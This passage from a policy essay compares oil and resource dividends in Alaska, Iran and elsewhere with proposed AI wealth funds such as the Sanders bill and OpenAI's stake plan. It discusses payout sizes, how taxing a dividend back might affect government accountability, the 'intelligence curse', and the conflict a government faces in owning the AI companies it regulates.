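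Iran's payments were much larger relative to income. Like many oil exporters, Iran had long shared its oil wealth by selling fuel cheaply at home, which mostly helps people who use a lot of it. Around the start of 2011, it raised energy prices and began paying cash to nearly every household instead. Berman (2018) puts the transfer at 29 percent of median family income, whereas Alaska's dividend was about 3 to 6 percent of household income when CGD took up the idea. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei studied Iranian household surveys and found no overall fall in hours worked or in the share of people working, and some increase among women and self-employed men.

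Inflation quickly eroded the payment's value. The cash may not have caused the inflation, since the same reform raised energy prices and sanctions soon weakened the currency. But a fixed sum in a weak currency protects people much less than it seems to.

Mongolia had already used copper and gold revenue to pay a benefit for children. In the 2008 election, the main parties competed to offer cash to everyone, years before the country's largest new mine produced anything. Moss says the politicians "overdid it", and they had to cut the program back. A rule that pays out a fixed share of money already received would have prevented this, but a party trying to win an election can also promise to change the rule.

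Bolivia uses gas revenue to fund a pension for the elderly. Checking somebody's age is easier than checking their income, and most people can expect to qualify eventually. But young workers get nothing from it for decades, so it gives them little reason to watch what the government does with the gas money now.

Suriname, a country of about 600,000 people, expects its royalties from new oil and gas to start in 2028. In 2024 President Chan Santokhi promised "Royalties for Everyone", under which each resident would receive a savings note worth $750, earning 7 percent a year and payable from future royalties. If the interest compounds, each note would be worth about $980 after four years, and all the notes together about $590 million. The notes are closer to debt than to a share of revenue, because the state would owe the same amount even if oil prices collapsed. Jennifer Geerlings-Simons replaced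 Santokhi as president after the 2025 election, and her government inherited her rival's election promise.

### CGD's answers to its critics

Moss and Majerowicz (2013), in *Top Ten Reasons Why Oil-to-Cash Won’t Work (And Rebuttals!)*, listed the objections they heard most often. Four were that the money would be better spent on infrastructure, on social services or on food and fuel subsidies, or saved as Norway does. Critics also expected cash to cause inflation, make people lazy and be spent on consumption instead of investment. The remaining objections were that dividends would not improve bad government, that poor countries lacked identity records and bank accounts, and that no politician would give up control of oil money. In their longer paper, *Oil-to-Cash Won't Work Here! Ten Common Objections* (2013), they often answer by asking what would realistically happen to the money otherwise.

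So far, neither Alaska's small payments nor Iran's large ones seem to have caused significant numbers of people to stop working. In his 2011 paper, Moss suggested that a government worried about this could cap the payment at, say, 10 percent of average income. Nigeria's payment would have been about 43 percent of income per head, larger even than Iran's.

Moss argued in the same paper that citizens' spending should not raise prices more than government spending of the same money. This is reasonable, but, as he acknowledged, the comparison does not apply if the government would otherwise save the money abroad. The argument also assumes that the government pays out only what it has. A government that prints money to keep up its dividends will push up prices.

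CGD argues that a universal dividend would lose less money to leakage than public services do. In Ghana, surveys found that 50 percent of education money and 80 percent of health money leaked, while a million fraudulent claimants would take only about 4 percent of a universal dividend. Electronic payment also cut the administrative cost of Brazil's family benefit from 14.7 percent of its value to 2.6 percent. But the 4 percent includes only false claims made when the dividend is paid out. Officials can also steal oil money before it reaches the dividend fund, and Alaska is a poor guide to how often that would happen in Ghana because it has reliable records and courts.

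The objection about politicians has proved the strongest. In 2025 Moss wrote that no country had fully adopted oil-to-cash. Liberia went as far as listing cash transfers as an option in its oil law, but its oil boom never came.

### What an AI dividend would pay

Sanders's bill has a 5 percent draw like Alaska's but does not guarantee anyone a payment. It authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less costs, but Congress would have to pass another law to spend the money. The bill mentions direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, and lets Congress decide how to divide the money, with no minimum for direct payments. Its findings cite Alaska's fund, which pays residents, and a Texas fund that distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for 2026–27.

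About 340 million people live in the United States. If Congress did pay out the whole draw in cash, each person would get:

annual payment = 5% × value of the fund ÷ 340 million

The table applies this to several funds. It uses OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and the $7 trillion estimate in the summary of Sanders's bill. The second row assumes every company covered by the bill gives 5 percent of its shares instead of 50.

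| Fund | Value | 5% draw | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Fund needed for $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

Valuations of AI companies change quickly, but each additional trillion dollars in the fund adds only about $147 per person per year. Even if OpenAI were worth ten times as much, the 5 percent stake would pay each American only about $63 a year. If the government instead sold the stake at the March valuation and gave away all the proceeds, each person would get a single payment of about $125.

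Sanders's $1,030 dividend would be almost the same as Alaska's, even though his fund would hold about $20,600 for each American and Alaska's holds about $153,000 for each recipient. The payments are similar because Alaska spends most of the money it withdraws from its fund on government. If Congress did the same and kept only 19 percent of withdrawals for dividends, each person would get a little under $200.

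An AI fund would probably also be less stable. Alaska invested its oil money in a broad mix of assets, so the dividend need not suffer when oil has a bad decade. Sanders's fund would start with only shares in AI companies and their suppliers, and it could not be required to sell them to fund a distribution. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year, so a crash in AI stocks would soon reduce the amount available. Schena (2026) raises a similar worry in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, noting that AI companies need a lot of cash and have uncertain prospects.

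### Why a dividend is not a basic income

Scott Goldsmith, in *The Alaska Dividend Program* (2010), found that Alaska's payment fits the definition of a basic income quite well, except that it fluctuates and is small. This is because the government sets a dividend by dividing the money it has by the number of people, whereas with a universal basic income it first decides how much people should get and then has to find the money.

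A basic income of $1,000 a month for everyone in the United States would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would need about $82 trillion to cover that, nearly six times what Sanders's estimate implies all the companies under his bill are worth together. A government could use taxes instead, as Amodei has suggested, and recover part of the cost from people who did not need the money. But a fund of AI shares could not pay for a basic income on its own unless those companies became far more valuable.

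Kaznacheev also objects to equating the dividend with a basic income, because he sees it as people's share of an asset they own together, not as a replacement for work. In practice, the more important difference is probably who bears the risk. When revenue falls, a dividend falls with it, whereas a government that has promised a basic income has to make up the difference. A dividend of $1,030 would also replace very little of the income of someone who lost a $50,000 job to AI.

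One advantage of a dividend is that it can act as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces workers and its owners keep the gains, the fund will grow as wages fall. But if competition forces the owners to pass the gains on to customers, workers could lose their jobs while the fund's shares do badly.

### Who should get the money?

AI companies earn money from customers worldwide, but OpenAI's proposal would give a stake only to American citizens. Sanders's bill refers both to "the American people" and to every man, woman and child in the United States, so Congress would have to decide what immigrants get. Neither plan offers anything to foreigners abroad who lose work to AI, such as a translator in Manila whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

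Anna Yelizarova proposes a dividend for the whole world in *The Missing Institution*. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with sharing the wealth from AI. She argues that AI draws on everyone's knowledge, and that the countries most exposed to job losses often have the least tax revenue to respond with. A global fund would collect the money through some mix of company shares, a stronger windfall clause, payments from businesses that automate their workforces, and national taxes.

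Yelizarova contrasts Alaska, where the state can cut the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. The tribe pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, protects the payments in tribal law and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. She wants people to have a similarly firm legal claim to AI wealth, but there is no world government to enforce it as the tribal government can for its members.

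The sums are also much smaller. Sanders's $350 billion, divided among 8.2 billion people, comes to about $43 each a year. Yelizarova would start with the poorest communities and expand later, which is a far better use of the money because the poorest billion people would get $350 each, or nearly a dollar a day. But that would mean giving up, at least at first, the equal payment to everyone that CGD wanted. A national government can afford to pay rich and poor alike because it can tax some of the money back from the rich, but nobody can levy such a tax worldwide.

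## Taxing it back: whether a dividend makes government answer to citizens

CGD wanted its tax to make government answer to citizens, as well as to recover money from people who did not need it. Once people receive a share of the oil revenue, they know roughly how much there is. The government then has to ask for some of it back, and people who have handed over money tend to care how officials spend it. Without a dividend, according to *How to use oil revenues efficiently*, a 2017 Brookings commentary, oil money goes directly from the company to the government, and citizens may not know the amount or think of it as theirs. In Chad, 99 percent of non-wage public health spending did not reach its intended use.

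### The model behind the tax

For CGD, Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues (2011), in *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies*, turned this reasoning into a game between a government and one representative citizen. The citizen moves first and decides how much to spend on monitoring. The government then divides its revenue between public goods, such as schools, and its officials' own consumption. Monitoring forces officials to go to more trouble to hide what they take, so they take less:

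amount diverted = 1 ÷ (effectiveness of monitoring × amount of monitoring)

Twice as much monitoring halves the theft. (Officials with ten times the revenue steal no more in this model, which is hard to believe.)

The citizen does not know how much oil revenue exists, and so cannot tell how many schools an hour of monitoring will produce. Being cautious, the citizen does less of it. Distribution reduces the uncertainty. If the government pays out a share α of its oil revenue R and taxes the payment at rate t, it has left:

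government revenue = (1 − α) × R + t × α × R

On CGD's sample card, the government pays out 50 percent of revenue R as a dividend (α) and taxes the dividend at 20 percent (t), so it ends up with 60 percent of R. The citizen knows the taxed part exactly because they paid it. They are still uncertain about the part the government never paid out, but its variance is only a quarter (0.5²) of the variance of R, so they monitor more.

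The dividend alone would provide this information, which is the argument's weak point. Someone who receives $50, and knows that 10 million people are sharing half the revenue, can work out that the total is $1 billion without paying any tax. The tax would have to matter because people resent losing money. The equations leave this out, since the citizen in the model cares about getting schools but not about whose money pays for them.

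In another version, the citizen can buy an audit of the government's revenue, and the audit costs less the more tax the citizen has paid. Monitoring rises with the tax rate up to about 20 percent, then falls because a heavily taxed citizen has less money to spend on it. Devarajan and colleagues chose the numbers behind the 20 percent figure for illustration, so the figure is not a guide to setting a real tax.

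In the equations, public goods depend on monitoring multiplied by government revenue. If the government has 60 percent of the revenue, monitoring must rise by more than two-thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), a large increase, for it to provide more public goods than it did by spending all the revenue directly. But citizens also have the other 40 percent in cash, so they could be better off with fewer public goods, especially if officials had been wasting most of the money.

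The larger problem is that in a country of millions, a citizen who spends a week reading the budget does all the work and gets a tiny fraction of the benefit. Devarajan and colleagues did find that, across 94 countries, those collecting more tax scored higher on an index of citizens' voice and government accountability, even after controlling for oil rents and income. But this may be partly because governments that people trust find it easier to collect tax.

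### Do people watch taxes more closely than windfalls?

Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who pays. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports one from Blora, an Indonesian district expecting oil and gas revenue. Before a local election, canvassers visited 1,863 people at home and paid them for their time. People in the tax group got 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and handed back 4,000 as a simulated tax. People in the windfall group got 10,000 and paid nothing, so both groups kept the same amount. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and less willing to support the incumbent, but there was little sign that it was more willing to take part in politics.

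Paler also told some participants that only about 30 percent of the district's budget went directly to programs and services for citizens. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference between the tax and windfall groups then disappeared, with people who had paid nothing just as angry as those who had paid the tax. If that holds elsewhere, publishing an honest budget would achieve much of what the tax is for, at far lower cost.

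*Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports on a game played in Uganda. A "leader" divided a fund of 10 units between their own salary and a "citizen", who could pay 1 unit to take 4 away from a leader who offered too little. In the tax version, the citizen earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the experimenters doubled to create the fund. In the windfall version, the citizen earned 5 and the fund came from outside. Players changed partners every round, so a citizen gained nothing from punishing a leader. The lowest offer citizens would accept without punishing the leader was typically 4 or 5 units, and paying tax raised it by 0.42 units.

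The experimenters then told citizens that 5 units of an oil-funded pot were their own share, without giving them the money. This raised the minimum by 0.44, about as much as the tax did. Telling them that oil belonged to all Ugandans had no effect. So a personal share, which a dividend would provide, may work as well as a tax. However, the leader in the game still held the citizen's share. Under oil-to-cash, citizens would already have theirs and might care less about what happened to the rest.

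The results were weaker outside the laboratory. In a national survey, the same team told Ugandans what their household's share of the country's oil or aid money would have been and had them plan how to spend it. Their sense of owning the money rose by about a third of a standard deviation. But an index of four actions, such as paying to text for budget information, rose by 0.04 standard deviations or less, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on action seemed somewhat larger among people who doubted their political influence, but the researchers had predicted the opposite, so this could easily be chance.

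De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, told 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans that a large sum was coming, and varied whether they said it would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. About 60 percent signed a petition for an independent agency to track the money, and the source made no meaningful difference to their willingness to act. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that people become more vigilant just because they are told money comes from taxes. But nobody in the experiment paid anything, so it did not test whether losing money to a tax makes people more vigilant.

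Actually paying tax does seem to matter. In laboratory games in Uganda, Martin found that taxing people's earnings made them 12 percent more willing to punish leaders, and made those with the most experience of paying tax 30 percent more willing. In a field experiment in Congo described by Alvarado and colleagues, the government began collecting a property tax in randomly chosen places. People there engaged more with the government, apparently because the collectors' visits convinced them that the state could do something for them.

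The tax probably has to be visible too. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes hidden in prices, such as value-added tax, create much less pressure on governments than taxes people pay directly. Withholding the tax at first, as CGD suggests, would hide it in a similar way, although a card showing the dividend before and after tax would help.

Citizens who put more pressure on government also don't always make better demands. Alvarado and colleagues ran an experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining revenue. Strengthening people's sense of owning local taxes made them more likely to say they would monitor the government, but no more likely to take action that required some sacrifice. Among those who wrote to their mayor, people told that the budget came from taxes asked for personal benefits more often than those told it came from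 mining.

### Oil and democracy

The country-level evidence is just as disputed. Political scientists had long found that oil states are less democratic than others, and many blamed the lack of taxation. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons do not separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country had any oil, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew.

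Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the whole period obscures a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the rent. Once governments nationalized their oil industries and captured the money themselves, oil does appear to have helped autocrats stay in power. This fits the theory of the rentier state, which concerns the revenue governments receive rather than the oil in the ground. A government that took half of the AI companies would be moving in the direction that Andersen and Ross consider dangerous. However, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that oil did not do this damage in countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered it.

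Alaska pays a dividend but has no state income tax, so its experience doesn't show whether taxing the dividend back makes government more accountable. The federal government does tax the dividend, but that gives Alaskans no particular reason to watch their own legislature. Devarajan and colleagues reported growing apathy in Alaska about public spending, and calls for new taxes to counter it. Their theory predicts this, but they offered little evidence for it.

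### Why would rulers agree?

A ruler who lives off oil revenue has a reason to keep it. Gillies thought a dividend had the best chance of being adopted under a new government or with a new source of revenue, because nobody was yet used to receiving the money. Competitive elections, a peace settlement that needs public support, or a leader who cares about being remembered well might also help. Her examples include a Kazakh opposition party that in 2004 offered voters 75 percent of the country's oil taxes, and opposition parties seem to like the idea more than governments do.

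Supporters reply that people who receive a universal payment will defend it. Edwards (2014), in *Resource wealth and direct dividend payments*, contrasts Alaska's fund, whose success many people attribute to the politics of its dividend, with Australia's mining tax, which faced opposition from a powerful industry, funded no checks to voters, and did not last. This explains well how a dividend survives, but not how one starts. Recipients may also defend only the check. The state can pay a bigger dividend by cutting schools, and Alaska's yearly budget fights are largely about that choice.

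One advantage AI has over oil is that no ministry or army depends on its revenue yet, so a dividend would not take money away from them. But the AI companies' shareholders already expect to receive that revenue.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the theory of the rentier state to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments build schools and keep courts honest largely because productive people pay more tax, and that companies pay good salaries because they need the workers. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, governments and companies can earn money without them and will lose the incentive to invest in them. Drago and Laine think this would be worse than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs some workers and will eventually run out of oil.

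One sign of the curse would be a change in where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that let their companies reinvest the money. A tax only on rent would avoid much of this problem, if governments could identify the rent.

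The theory probably gives too much weight to revenue. Retired people in democracies cost the state a great deal, yet politicians compete to protect their pensions because retirees vote. Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can break the curse, and Norway is their main example. But pensioners also have advantages that a permanently jobless population would lack. They paid in for decades, and workers support pensions because they expect to collect one.

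Autocracies are a greater worry. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per head a year from resources and kept the same ruler for decades. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that fear.

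### Taxing a dividend that people live on

The tax-back was designed for people who also earn a living. If an AI dividend of $30,000 a year is nearly all of someone's income and the government taxes it at 20 percent, that person is left with $24,000. The government could have just sent a check for $24,000, and the citizen could not have refused to pay the tax, since the government held the money all along. Unlike the kings of England and France, a government that taxes only its own dividend does not have to bargain with taxpayers for revenue.

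Taxing a dividend might still make people more demanding of government, but the evidence is discouraging. Alvarado and colleagues describe an online experiment by Sjursen in which taxation made people readier to punish a leader only if they had earned the money and held it before paying. People would hold a dividend before paying tax on it, but they would not have earned it. The Ugandan game is more hopeful, because people there became more demanding over oil money they had neither earned nor held. Telling people clearly what their share is might therefore do more good than taxing it.

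Another difficulty is that monitoring a government costs money, since newspapers, unions and lawsuits all need funding. In the model of Devarajan and colleagues, citizens pay for this monitoring out of private income. Citizens with no wages would have only the dividend to spend on it, so a government could reduce scrutiny by cutting the dividend.

At the scale of current proposals, taxing the dividend back would add little to the reasons Americans already have to watch their government. A 20 percent tax on the $1,030 dividend that Sanders's fund might support would raise about $70 billion a year, while the federal government already collects more than $5 trillion, much of it from wages. The tax would add most to accountability in a country with large AI revenue, a weak tax system and a population still at work, but few countries are likely to have all three.

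People without jobs could still vote, sue and protest, but they could not strike, and they could not refuse to pay tax on the dividend if the government deducted the tax before paying the dividend. They would have to rely much more on the law, so the kind of legal claim they have matters.

### Three ways to protect the payment

A constitutional right to the dividend, as in the Nigerian and Iraqi proposals, would be harder for a legislature to repeal than an ordinary law. The right would have to cover the payment itself, since Alaska protects its fund's principal but legislators have still cut the dividend. A right to a fixed share of revenue would be more secure, though it would need independent courts and a government that obeys them. A government might not obey the courts if AI made it much stronger than its citizens.

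Giving people their own shares would keep the asset out of the annual budget. To stop the payments, a government would have to confiscate the property of millions of people, which is harder than passing a smaller appropriation. But many poor people would sell early, perhaps for very little, and a few buyers could end up with most of the shares. A ban on selling would prevent this but make the shares less like property and more like a government benefit. The plan would also need a source of shares for children born later. And small shareholders have little say in what a company does, including whether it pays a dividend.

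Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate would keep the public's half of each AI company together and have a seven-member commission vote the shares. The commission would appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own stock in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. No more than four could belong to the same party, but if one party controlled both houses, it would draw up all the lists.

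This would give the public far more influence over AI companies than individual shares would, but it would do little to protect the dividend, which individual shares would protect better. The commission has to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. It has no duty to pay citizens, and Congress would still decide each year whether they got anything. A country could combine a voting fund with a constitutional right to part of the fund's income, but the bill does not attempt this.

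### Can a government regulate companies it owns?

A government that owns AI shares makes money when AI companies do, and some safety rules would cost those companies a lot. Suppose a rule delaying powerful new models reduced the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10 percent. The 5 percent annual draw would fall by $35 billion, or about $103 per American. Every voter who received a dividend would then have a small financial reason to oppose the rule, and the companies would point this out to them. Public support for the dividend, which makes it hard to abolish, could therefore turn into support for the industry.

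Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this is part of the attraction for OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. In the oil industry, one American agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore drilling and policed its safety until 2010. The government broke the agency up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, partly because those two roles conflicted.

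The best reply is that the conflict already exists, because the federal government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent and wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones whether or not it owns them. Ownership at least brings some control. Under the bill, the public's directors could put safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The directors could also act on what they learned in the boardroom long before Congress passed a law. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out failing companies and requires the commission to publish its votes. Norway owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and regulates it through separate agencies, so a well-run state can be both owner and regulator.

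The reply works better for Sanders's plan than for OpenAI's. Under Sanders's plan, commissioners with half the votes could force a company to delay a dangerous model, if they were willing to accept the loss. Under OpenAI's, a donated 5 percent stake would give the government a reason to want high share prices but very little power over what the companies did. A tax is safer if the aim is only to raise money for a dividend, because voters wouldn't be watching the share prices of the companies their government regulates.
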